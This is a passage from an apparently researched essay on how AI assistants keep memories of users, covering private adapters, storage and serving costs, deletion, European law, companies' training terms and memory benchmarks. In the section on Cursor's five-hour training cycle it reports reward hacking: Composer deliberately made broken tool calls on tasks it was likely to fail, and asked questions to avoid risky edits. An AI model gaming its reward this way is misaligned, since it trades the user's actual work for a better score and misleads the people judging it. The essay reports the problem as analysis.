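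Slowing down by a factor of two or three is expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it is far less than Pope's factor of a thousand. Some of the slowdown is avoidable. The standard software reserved enough processing blocks for every adapter to handle the full batch, even if the adapter was serving a single request. Reserving only what the busiest adapter needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%. Li and colleagues also switched adapters off partway through an answer and let the shared model finish. Together, these changes raised the number of requests served by up to three times, while accuracy fell by an average of 2.9% in relative terms.

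An adapter slows a model by a larger percentage when the model has been made cheaper to run. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model, at three levels of numerical precision. One adapter added 16% to the response time at 16 bits, 26% at 8 bits and 43% at 4 bits, because lower precision sped up the main model but not the adapter. They then rearranged the work so that the chip did most of the adapter's calculation while it was still reading the main weights. On one type of Nvidia chip, this cut the adapter's added time from 42% of a layer's time to 6%. With 32 adapters, the gain in throughput was smaller, mostly 5–9%.

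Adapters take up a smaller share of the computation in wider models, which favours the large developers. A model's main calculation grows with the square of its width, while the adapter's grows only in proportion to the width.

Serving adapters is harder when they do not all fit in the chips' memory. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, served 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and varied how many the chips could hold at once. When the chips could hold only a small share, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for a first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. Moving the adapters to dedicated servers let the system handle about three times as many requests within its time limits. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that placing adapters according to their size and popularity required half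 as many GPUs as S-LoRA, an earlier system.

These systems work better when many requests use the same adapter, because it can then stay in memory. A firm's adapter might serve hundreds of employees all day, but the vegetarian user's would sit idle until she opened the app, and the system would then have to load it for her alone. Published tests also involve a few thousand adapters at most, so they give only a rough idea of how these systems would perform in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

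### Storing 500 million adapters

A hypothetical example shows how much space private adapters would take. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each user's adapter changes two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers in every layer. The adapter has rank 16, which means that A is 8,192 by 16 and B is 16 by 8,192. The total is then:

2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers for each matrix

262,144 × 2 × 80 ≈ 42 million numbers for each user

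At 16 bits per number, an adapter of 42 million numbers takes up 84 megabytes. A text profile of 4,000 tokens, like the one Khemani found in ChatGPT, takes up about 16 kilobytes. For 500 million users, the adapters would need about 42 petabytes, roughly 5,000 times as much as the 8 or so terabytes needed for the profiles.

Disk space is cheap enough that the difference is not decisive. Assuming a gigabyte costs two cents a month, storing the adapters would cost about $10 million a year, or two cents per user. A large company could afford that, even with several backup copies, for a feature that clearly improved its product.

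An adapter's size depends heavily on the model's design. Many recent models have several sub-networks called experts in each layer, each used for only some inputs, and a full adapter needs parameters for every expert. Chen and colleagues calculated that a rank-64 adapter takes 1.05 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B, which has no experts, but 6.18 gigabytes for Qwen3 30B A3B, a smaller model with 128 experts.

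Sui and colleagues instead built a method that learns a library of components shared by all users, then gives each person a code of just eight numbers. It did better than private adapters and retrieval on all six tasks. The system still reads the user's history to pick components from the library, so the code does not replace that history.

| What the company stores for each user | Size per user | Size for 500 million users |
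|---|---:|---:|
| Eight-number code from Sui and colleagues | 16 bytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Text profile of 4,000 tokens | 16 kilobytes | 8 terabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter from the example | 84 megabytes | 42 petabytes |
| Rank-64 adapter for Qwen3 30B A3B, from Chen and colleagues | 6.18 gigabytes | 3,100 petabytes |
| Full copy of Llama 3 70B, from Chen and colleagues | 140 gigabytes | 70,000 petabytes |

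Once the model starts work, a profile can take up more space than an adapter, because the chips store intermediate results for each token of context. According to Chen and colleagues, these results take 0.31 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens for Llama 3 70B, so a 4,000-token profile would occupy about 1.2 gigabytes, around 14 times as much as the 84-megabyte adapter. Other models need much less space for context, and nobody outside the companies knows the figure for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

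*PLoRA* (Yu, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that serving 1,000 adapters on a model with 13 billion weights takes more than 1.3 terabytes of memory, over 15 times what one high-end GPU has. In the paper's breakdown of a workload on a model of that size, the adapters used only 21.5% of the memory and the stored context used 76.3%. Storage is therefore a weak explanation for why the companies prefer text.

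### Updating a memory and rereading it

Text has running costs too. Khemani divides them into the cost of updating a profile and the cost of having the model read it in every conversation:

total cost = updates × cost per update + conversations × profile length × price per token

By his figures, ChatGPT used more computing to read its profile, which was long and revised every few days, while Claude used more to update its profile, which was short and revised daily. If computing were unlimited, he would update the profile after every conversation and let it grow to 400,000 tokens.

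These costs have already determined who gets memory. For more than a year after paying users got dreaming, OpenAI had no version for free users that was both good enough and practical at their scale. OpenAI said it could offer them one in June 2026 because recent improvements had cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth. It did not say whether the saving came from writing the memories or from using them. If even text memories were too expensive for free users until 2026, training an adapter for each of them would have been much harder to justify.

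An adapter could save money in the long run if it meant the model no longer had to reread the user's profile. Suppose the vegetarian user has 30 conversations a month and the model reads her 4,000-token profile once in each, for a total of 120,000 tokens. Training on a token takes up to about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so replacing the profile with an adapter would save money only if training used fewer than about 40,000 tokens a month. That allows about ten passes over her profile, which is not much given that the better training methods rewrite each fact many times.

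If each member of a 50-person team has 30 conversations a month that draw on the same 100,000 tokens of documents, the model reads 150 million tokens that month. One adapter shared by the team could use 50 million tokens of training and still break even. Both this estimate and the previous one make the adapter look better than it is, because a provider can cache text that the model reads repeatedly. Lin, of the start-up Engram, conceded to Sequoia Capital that caching solves part of the problem.

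Engram starts with teams because, according to Biderman, they are more disciplined about collecting information and have built up more of it over the years. He expects personal computers and phones to be useful targets one day. Khemani is less sure about individuals. He says a business can spread the cost of training over its employees or customers, but it is unclear who would pay for a model trained for one person.

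The cost of making an adapter may fall sharply. *Per-User Multi-LoRA*, a set of technical notes, describes Profile-to-PEFT, in which a second network reads a summary of the user and produces an adapter in 0.57 seconds, about 33 times faster than training one. So far, the faster method seems to produce less effective adapters. In Sui and colleagues' tests, they beat retrieval on only three of the six tasks.

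### Correcting and erasing what an assistant knows

If the vegetarian user starts eating fish, she can open Claude's settings, find the topic about her diet and change it. The correction then applies to every later conversation. She can also tell Claude in a chat to forget something, or reset its memory, which permanently deletes everything in it. If she turns off the setting that allows Claude to save sensitive topics, those entries are removed too.

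Deleting text is not always this simple. A Claude topic remains after the chat it came from is deleted. If she instead deletes the topic about her Singapore trip but keeps the chat, Claude's search can still find the trip there. With ChatGPT, she can correct the summary but can't read the underlying profile, so she can't check that a detail has gone. But these are faults of product design, and a company could fix them by recording which chats each memory came from and deleting the memory and chats together, much as Claude's older daily summary dropped material from deleted chats.

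A chat used to train the weights that everyone shares leaves no single entry to delete, because training changes many weights slightly and later training changes the same weights again. The surest way to remove the chat's influence is to return to a version of the model from before it saw the chat and repeat the training without it. Doing this for every request would be far too expensive. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the weights until the model stops producing the information. It is difficult to prove that the information is gone, because a model can stop answering questions about a fact while traces of it remain.

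A private adapter falls between the two. The company can erase everything in the adapter by deleting its file, which may be easier than finding scattered notes. Removing one fact is more work, because the company has to train a new adapter without it. The company needs the remaining facts as text for that training, so it would probably keep a written memory anyway.

Making adapters smaller can bring back the problem of shared weights. In Sui and colleagues' method, deleting a person's eight numbers is easy, but the shared library was trained on many other people's histories. Someone whose history helped train the library could not withdraw it by deleting eight numbers.

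### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data erased. Companies normally have a month to respond. The law makes exceptions, for example when a company needs the data for a legal claim, and it does not require a particular storage format.

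These duties are much easier to meet with text. A company can send the vegetarian user a copy of her profile, and she can see that it is out of date. She would learn nothing from the 42 million numbers in an adapter, and the GDPR requires companies to communicate in an intelligible form. Access and correction are therefore bigger obstacles for private adapters than erasure is.

The law can also apply to shared weights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete the training data or even the model. This gives companies a reason to be cautious, but OpenAI still trains on the chats of users who leave the relevant setting on.

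Europeans have often had to wait for memory features. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats in April 2025, it left out the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and told reporters that local rules required extra outside reviews. Gemini's automatic memory took eight months to reach Britain, and Google still does not offer Personal Intelligence there or in the EU. Google has not published a detailed explanation.

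Every delayed feature already worked by supplying text to the model, so these delays don't show that European law pushed the companies towards text. The regulatory difficulty seems to come from collecting and combining so much personal information, and an adapter trained on the same chats would raise the same questions.

### Which of these reasons would last

Cost and deletion are good reasons for a company to keep personal details as text, whatever its researchers think about learning. This is largely why the earlier likelihood-ratio example used an 85% chance that a developer with no commitment to external memory would release a text feature anyway. Even if adapters were clearly proven to personalise better, their absence from ChatGPT would not be strong evidence that OpenAI is committed to external memory.

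Cost and deletion explain much less about shared weights. A company can train a new accounting skill into the model that everyone uses and still batch all its users together. It avoids the cost of serving adapters, and training material without personal details raises few deletion problems. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google decided to stop teaching shared models new skills after release and rely on notes instead, there would have to be another reason.

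The cost of adapters is the reason most likely to become less important. Several improvements in serving them date from 2026, and methods that produce an adapter in under a second could remove much of the training cost. Businesses would probably benefit first, because many employees can share one adapter and Google already lets business customers train adapters for Gemini. But lower costs would not make an adapter readable or make it easier to remove one person's chat from weights that everyone shares.

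## Whether users' chats reach the shared weights anyway

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to keep separate weights for the vegetarian user, but her chats may still help change the weights she shares with everyone else. A company can save a text note from a chat for her next conversation and also use that chat to train a later model.

### One chat, two paths

Suppose she uses a personal ChatGPT account to check her firm's invoices. ChatGPT misses a duplicate, and she explains that one supplier, which she names, sends every invoice twice under different dates.

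On the first path, the chat goes into the assistant's memory of her. ChatGPT's background process may add the supplier's habit to her profile, probably within days if Khemani's estimate for the older version still holds. Claude would save an entry during the chat. Google has not said how soon a new conversation reaches Gemini's memory.

If her "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may also use the chat to train models, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in it. Ideally, those steps remove the supplier's name but keep the pattern of one invoice appearing under two dates, and a later model gets better at spotting duplicates for any firm. OpenAI does not publish how it selects chats or how long it takes before a released model has been trained on them.

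The note can follow the chat down the second path, a right that OpenAI has reserved since it first announced memory in February 2024.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as separate settings. A user can therefore let ChatGPT remember her without contributing to training, or contribute to training without being remembered. A temporary chat is used for neither unless she saves it, in which case it becomes an ordinary chat and follows her account's settings.

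Memory and training are harder to separate in Gemini. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a setting called Keep Activity determines whether Google saves a user's chats in her activity history and may train on them. Gemini's memory uses the same history. A user can turn memory off and leave Keep Activity on, but if she turns Keep Activity off to avoid training, her future chats won't be saved in the history that memory uses.

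### What the current terms allow

All three companies treat personal and business accounts differently.

| Account | Can the company train on chats? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes by default; the user can turn this off |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; OpenAI's API | No by default; an organisation can opt in where OpenAI offers the option |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it |
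| Claude for Work, Government and Education; Anthropic's API | No by default; a customer can opt in |
| Gemini on a personal account | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Only with the customer's permission |

Claude's consumer terms changed most recently. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change covers new chats and old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if not. Users still had this choice in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

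Companies may still train on some chats from users who have opted out. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if she has turned training off. Feedback in Gemini can include her chats from the last 24 hours. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for feedback, and another for conversations that its systems flag for safety review.

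It is also unclear whether Anthropic trains on Claude's memory entries. The company lists whole conversations, custom styles and conversation preferences as possible training data, but does not mention memory entries. Google's terms are broader. Google may use the data it collects to improve its models, and that data includes the "personalized insights" that Gemini generates. When a user imports memories from another assistant, Google saves them in the user's activity and may train on them. A user who has never let OpenAI train on her ChatGPT memories could therefore add them to Google's training data by moving them to Gemini.

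The two paths also differ in how easily she can change her mind. If she deletes a note about the supplier, later conversations no longer receive it. But according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a Claude user withdraws permission to train, her chats remain in models already trained and in training that has already begun. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini user's chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, detached from her account, even if she deletes the original. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from a model's outputs, which is a weaker promise than removing it from the weights.

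The rules for business customers matter more to how assistants will learn jobs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, barred the company from training on customers' content from paid services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* now let a business allow such training by joining the Development Partner Program. Google does not train the models behind Workspace even on the feedback that business users send.

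If the user checks the same invoices in her firm's business workspace, the second path is closed by default. Pooled training on consumer chats will therefore miss much of the office work that developers would want their models to learn from. It will still include some, because people use personal accounts for work and Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code. But for most business customers, what an assistant learns from daily use can accumulate only in their own notes or in weights trained for them alone.

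### Training a model to use its notes

Changes to the shared weights can also make external memory work better. A model has to choose which details to save, when to look them up and when to ignore them. Training can improve these skills without putting any user's details into the weights.

The companies have documented two examples. In *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about a personalised review of 2025, OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Google's example concerns what the model looks up rather than what it writes. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, needed his minivan's licence plate number while queuing at a tyre shop, and Gemini found it in one of his photos. In the post introducing Personal Intelligence, Google says it does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. It trains on prompts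 and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data, so that the model learns it can locate a licence plate number when asked, while the number itself stays in the photo.

Neither company has published the training method, and OpenAI's help page gives no details. A standing instruction in the context could produce some of the same behaviour. Job advertisements for post-training work on personalisation suggest that both companies are doing more of this, but they only describe work the companies want done.

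Beyond that, outsiders are guessing. OpenAI could use the scores from its memory tests as rewards in training, much as *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes, but it has described them only as tests. It might also learn from chats in which memory went wrong. If thousands of users reply "I eat fish now" to a vegetarian recipe, a later model trained on those chats could become more careful with old notes about diet. That would be sensible, but no company has confirmed doing it.

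A ChatGPT that handles memories better next year may therefore owe the improvement to a better memory system, to new weights or to both.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has given the clearest public account of frequent pooled updates, through its work on Composer, the agent that can receive new weights every five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
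2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept Composer's edits.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights in the direction that the rewards favour.
4. Cursor runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. After the updates, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many updates produced them. Still, the results are evidence that a company can use its users' behaviour to improve a working product within hours.

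The main reason for the speed is mathematical. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the method, called policy gradient, in their account of Cursor's Tab model. Let θ stand for the weights, c for the code on the screen, a for the model's suggestion, p for the probability the model gives to that suggestion, and R for the reward. The direction in which to change the weights is then:

direction = average of [R × ∇ log p(a | c, θ)]

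The symbol ∇ marks the change in θ that would make the suggestion more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the suggestion earned a high reward, and in the opposite direction if the reward was negative. The formula holds only if the average is taken over suggestions from the current model. Once the weights change, the old data comes from a previous model, so Cursor needs new reactions from users before the next step. Training on old data is possible but harder, and it raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

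Learning from live use also gives the model new ways to cheat. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less.

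A general assistant would probably find similar loopholes. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, because users complain when the work isn't done. This argument is more convincing for code, which either runs or fails, than for advice, which a user may like and never check.

### Why her lesson does not stay hers

Even a five-hour training cycle would not teach ChatGPT to remember the vegetarian user's supplier, partly because the companies try to keep their models from learning about individual users. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI says its models are built to learn "about the world, not about private individuals".

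Her chat is also a tiny part of the data. If it contains 2,000 tokens and a cycle uses 2 billion, it makes up one millionth. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from users so noisy that training needed large batches to make progress, so one person's reactions would be far too few for this method.

More data would not solve the problem, because shared weights have to suit the average user. Suppose 5% of the people who ask for dinner ideas are vegetarian. A chicken recipe pleases 90% of the others and none of the vegetarians, while a lentil recipe pleases 70% of the others and all of the vegetarians. The shares of all users who are satisfied are:

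chicken: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

lentils: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 1 = 71.5%

If most users eat meat, a model that knows nothing about the person asking will learn to suggest chicken. A vegetarian will still get the wrong recipe, even if training counted every vegetarian's complaint correctly. With a note about her diet in the context, a model with the same weights can suggest lentils to her and chicken to others.

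If the weights did store the name of her supplier, anyone using the model might be able to extract it, so it would not be private either.

Training on a smaller group of users makes what the model learns more specific. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose programmers may have different habits from everyone else's. Such a version could learn how one firm likes its code written. But the pooled update would become a weight update for one organisation, with less data behind it and some of the extra serving costs of private weights.

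### How often is often enough

Patel describes continual learning as a model's weights "getting updated from deployment". ChatGPT already meets that definition, since OpenAI trains later models on users' conversations. But Patel also complains that the labs waste what their models encounter in use, so he evidently wants something faster or more thorough.

Much depends on what counts as the learner. Each released set of weights stays fixed, so no single version learns anything after release. ChatGPT as a product does learn, because each new version can build on the use of earlier ones. A useful way to compare update schedules is to ask how long a lesson takes to come back to users. If a company collects chats for some period and then trains on them all together, the average wait is:

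average delay = collection period ÷ 2 + time to train, test and release

Suppose a company collects chats for 90 days and then needs another 60 to produce the new model. A chat would wait 105 days on average before that model was ready. The firm would do its monthly accounts about three times before a lesson about duplicate invoices arrived. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, the lesson could arrive before the next monthly accounts, or even before the next morning. Both schedules are too slow to help when the user's employer moved a trip an hour ago.

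How often pooled training must update the model to count as continual learning therefore depends on the job. For monthly accounts, an update every week or two would let the model learn from one month's mistakes before the next month's work. For a daily job, an overnight update would be closer to how an employee improves. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that most providers release a new model only every few months, which is more like replacing the employee with a better-trained successor.

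The model also has to retain what it learns. An assistant that updated every hour but forgot last month's lessons would adapt quickly without accumulating much. Cursor tests each version of Composer for significant declines before releasing it, but it has not reported whether what Composer learned in one cycle survives hundreds of later ones.

How soon a model can learn from its users also depends on when their feedback arrives. Most of Composer's tasks are short, so it usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. Feedback on the firm's accounts may come much later. If an auditor finds the duplicate payment at the end of the year, even a model updated every hour could not have learned about it in the spring.

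## Whether stored text can replace learning in the weights

Until training adds a lesson about duplicate invoices to the shared weights, the vegetarian user's firm has to rely on notes. Notes could replace training altogether if they gave the assistant the right facts about her and her firm and also made it better at doing the accounts. Researchers have tested whether notes can do each of these things, but rarely both in the same experiment.

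### How well stored text preserves facts

OpenAI scored three generations of ChatGPT's memory on recalling facts about the user, following their preferences and staying current. In the preferences test, for example, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. In the test of staying current, the right answer depends on how much time has passed.

OpenAI presented the scores in charts, and The Decoder reported most of them:

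| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and dreaming | 2026: rebuilt dreaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Two of these numbers are less certain. The 2025 score for preferences comes from Aesop Academy (2026), an education site, and the 2024 score for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026).

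Between 2025 and 2026, errors fell by almost half on tests of recall and staying current, and by about a third on tests of preferences. If OpenAI ran the later tests with a newer model, some of the improvement may have come from the model rather than the memory system. The 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

Outside researchers often test memory systems with LongMemEval, which *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes as a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The questions test whether a system can find a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, detect that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when it lacks the information. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts published results for memory systems between 68% and 85%, depending on the supplier, the model and the version of the test. The smaller version has about 115,000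 tokens of history per question, which many current models can read in full without searching, and the larger version has 1.5 million.

Every question in LongMemEval is a direct request for something that came up in the chats. People rarely talk to an assistant that way. The vegetarian user is more likely to ask what to cook for her sister's birthday than whether she eats meat.

*MemUse* (2026) gave models a record of earlier sessions, then tested them on direct questions about the facts in it and on ordinary messages whose answers should draw on it. For GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on direct questions varied by about 33 points between the smallest and largest capacities of seven memory set-ups. Scores for replies to the ordinary messages varied by 8.2 points at most and didn't rise with capacity. In a breakdown of the failures, 39% were generic replies that ignored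 the context.

The models needed to get better at recognising when a fact mattered, and a developer could train that skill into the shared weights. A bigger store would not help, because the models could already produce the facts when asked.

### Three ways a memory goes wrong

Khemani's entry about Bengaluru was correct when ChatGPT saved it but later went out of date. In OpenAI's example of the consequences, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for a takeaway that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT recommends 24-hour places in Singapore. Stored text is well suited to fixing this kind of error because software can date an entry and rewrite it later. OpenAI's scores for staying current rose sharply, which suggests that rewriting works, although the 2026 system still failed a quarter of the tests.

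The background process recorded a possible trip to Turkey in Khemani's profile as one he had taken. Khemani points out that its dates overlapped with his trip to Thailand, so ChatGPT could have asked him which trip he took. He thinks the product's design is at fault, because a language model can notice the conflict.

The same error appears in other products. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that when two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed facts. If the assistant suggests a hotel in Singapore and the user changes the subject, the assistant may record that she chose it.

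Dash and colleagues give a more favourable picture of ChatGPT. They traced most of its saved memories to things users had said, though ChatGPT sometimes stretched what the users meant. But this kind of check could miss an error like the one in Khemani's memories. He had talked about going to Turkey, so an entry about a visit there would closely match his own words.

ChatGPT based the Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's picture on a true and current fact, but he didn't want that fact used there. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being in the town. He told it to remove the sign and got the picture he had asked for. Pathways AI complains of similar behaviour in Claude, citing an answer about fruit flies that ends by relating them to the user's job search.

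OpenAI's tests would probably catch few errors of this kind. As the company describes them, they mostly use prompts that memory should affect, so an assistant could score well and still mention Half Moon Bay in unrelated chats. The closest they come is checking whether the assistant follows instructions such as not to bring up a certain person again.

### What a private adapter adds

Training a user's details into an adapter would not make it easier to correct details of an old trip, but it might help the assistant use what it knows more naturally. Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani compared retrieval with adapters for personalisation in 2024, and researchers have since tested newer methods. Sui and colleagues found that adapters beat retrieval on five of six tasks. But predicting how someone would tag a film is different from stating a fact about them or recognising that they never mentioned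 a given fact.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested these abilities separately on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In a test using the work of 50 writers, training an adapter on a writer's past work raised the probability the model gave to each token of their other writing by about 60% on average. Retrieval raised it by about 6%.

The test of facts used chat histories that Claude wrote for 50 invented users. Some questions were about facts in the history, such as where the user lived. Others were about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy, and the right answer was that the subject had not come up.

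| System | Correct when the fact was in the history | Correct when the fact was absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to admit when nothing relevant turned up | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter with an instruction to admit ignorance | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The adapter recalled more about the users than retrieval did, but it also produced made-up facts. (Deng's introduction gives the adapter's recall as 56.3%, not 73.7%, but even the lower figure is well above retrieval's.) When a search finds nothing relevant, the system has a reason to answer that the subject never came up, whereas an adapter provides no such signal. Switching off part of each adapter in Deng's tests raised accuracy on absent facts by 33 points but lowered recall by 20, so the same weights seem to contribute to both correct recall and made-up answers.

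Retrieval had the opposite fault. It was quick to answer "we have not discussed that", so it did well on facts that had never come up and badly on facts that had. Its 35.3% result is therefore a poor guide to a product like ChatGPT, which puts a whole profile in the context.

The adapter's advantage in style almost disappeared when Deng repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, while retrieval's lead on absent facts grew from 46 points to 79. Deng also had adapters predict real people's product ratings. The adapters were right 31.5% of the time, well below the 59.5% they would have scored by always guessing the most common rating. Deng attributes the low score to the model's failure to follow the answer format. Restricting its output to the digits 1 to 5 raised the score to 100%, but a perfect score is so unlikely when predicting people's opinions that the test itself may be flawed.

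The case for adapters is therefore strongest for someone's writing style and weakest for facts where a wrong answer does harm. If the vegetarian user asks whether she has told the assistant about any allergies, it is worse for the assistant to invent one than to admit it doesn't know.

### Skills from written lessons

High scores on recall tests are little evidence that an assistant can learn a job. An assistant that was learning to do a user's accounts, for example, would catch a larger share of the duplicate invoices in December than in January.

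Researchers can measure improvement by giving an agent a series of related tasks and comparing it with the same agent starting afresh each time. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with written lessons. Before each task, the software searches a growing file for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the context. Afterwards, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes new lessons in general terms. One lesson began as advice to look for navigation links and, with more experience, became advice to check the results against the task's requirements.

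On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the lessons raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may write better lessons or need them less.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when it received records of past attempts instead of general lessons, reaching only 42.1% on WebArena. Adding lessons from failed attempts to those from successful ones raised the agent's success rate on shopping websites from 46.5% to 49.7%.

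The method also worked with unreliable feedback. The model that judged the attempts on shopping websites was right only 72.7% of the time, yet results barely changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. This matters for ordinary work because the user won't review every invoice Claude checks.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the lessons on Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, and found especially clear gains on new types of website. On those sites, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of individual steps right with lessons and 31.9% without. It rarely finished a whole task, though the lessons raised its success rate from 1.0% to 1.6%.

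Storing lessons as text doesn't damage a model's other abilities, because its weights stay the same. But the text can lose information when software shortens it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which shortening the context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some rules about how the model should behave. It also cites two methods in which written skills developed by one model were useful to other models too. So when Anthropic releases a new version of Claude, a firm could keep at least part of what the old version had learned about the firm's accounts.

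### Training without as much forgetting

For the weight-update route, the main problem is still catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to limit it by changing very few weights at a time. The lead author, Jessy Lin, is one of Engram's founders. Their model has a layer with a million memory slots, each a small set of weights, and uses only a few of them for each token. When new text arrives, software scores each slot:

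score = share of the new text's lookups that use the slot × log[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

The background batches are samples of general text. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. If all 1,000 use a slot, the logarithm is zero and so is the slot's score. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main test of facts, so it leaves alone the slots that the model uses throughout general text.

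The researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights and tested how much it forgot using separate general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, 71% with an adapter, and 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts just as well with the sparse method as with the other two.

Other researchers have since found less forgetting with this approach, though not always as much learning. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it on a model with half a billion weights, using medical exam questions, in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. The sparse method raised the model's exam score by 2.5 points and changed two measures of its general abilities by only about one point. An adapter and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but caused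 clear forgetting. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), the sparse method again caused little forgetting, while with full fine-tuning the model learned little and its mathematical reasoning was badly damaged.

These experiments mostly concern facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for those today. They doubt that retrieval suits coding and reasoning, and hope sparse training will eventually let agents get better at programming as they work. They had not yet tested the method on those skills. *ReasoningBank* suggests that retrieved text can help with programming, though it raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by only three to five points.

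### Both routes on the same tasks

Separate experiments can't establish which route works better, because they use different models and tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Apple, tested both routes on the same tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, and worked through four series of related tasks, 109 in all. The four series involved fixing problems in a single code library, repairing faulty queries to a financial database, managing files, and taking measurements in a simulated laboratory.

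The agent attempted each task 16 times in parallel, and could then learn from those attempts and try again. Only the first round counted towards its score, so any improvement in the score had to come from what it had learned on earlier tasks.

For the external-memory route, the researchers put transcripts of earlier attempts in the context, along with the results. For the weight-update route, they trained an adapter with reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. The method compares each attempt with the others in its round:

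advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the round

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns one point, the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, so training makes the actions in a successful attempt (0.75) more likely and those in a failed one (−0.25) less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the adapter learns nothing from that round. A transcript of a failed attempt can still be useful, because it may include the layout of the database.

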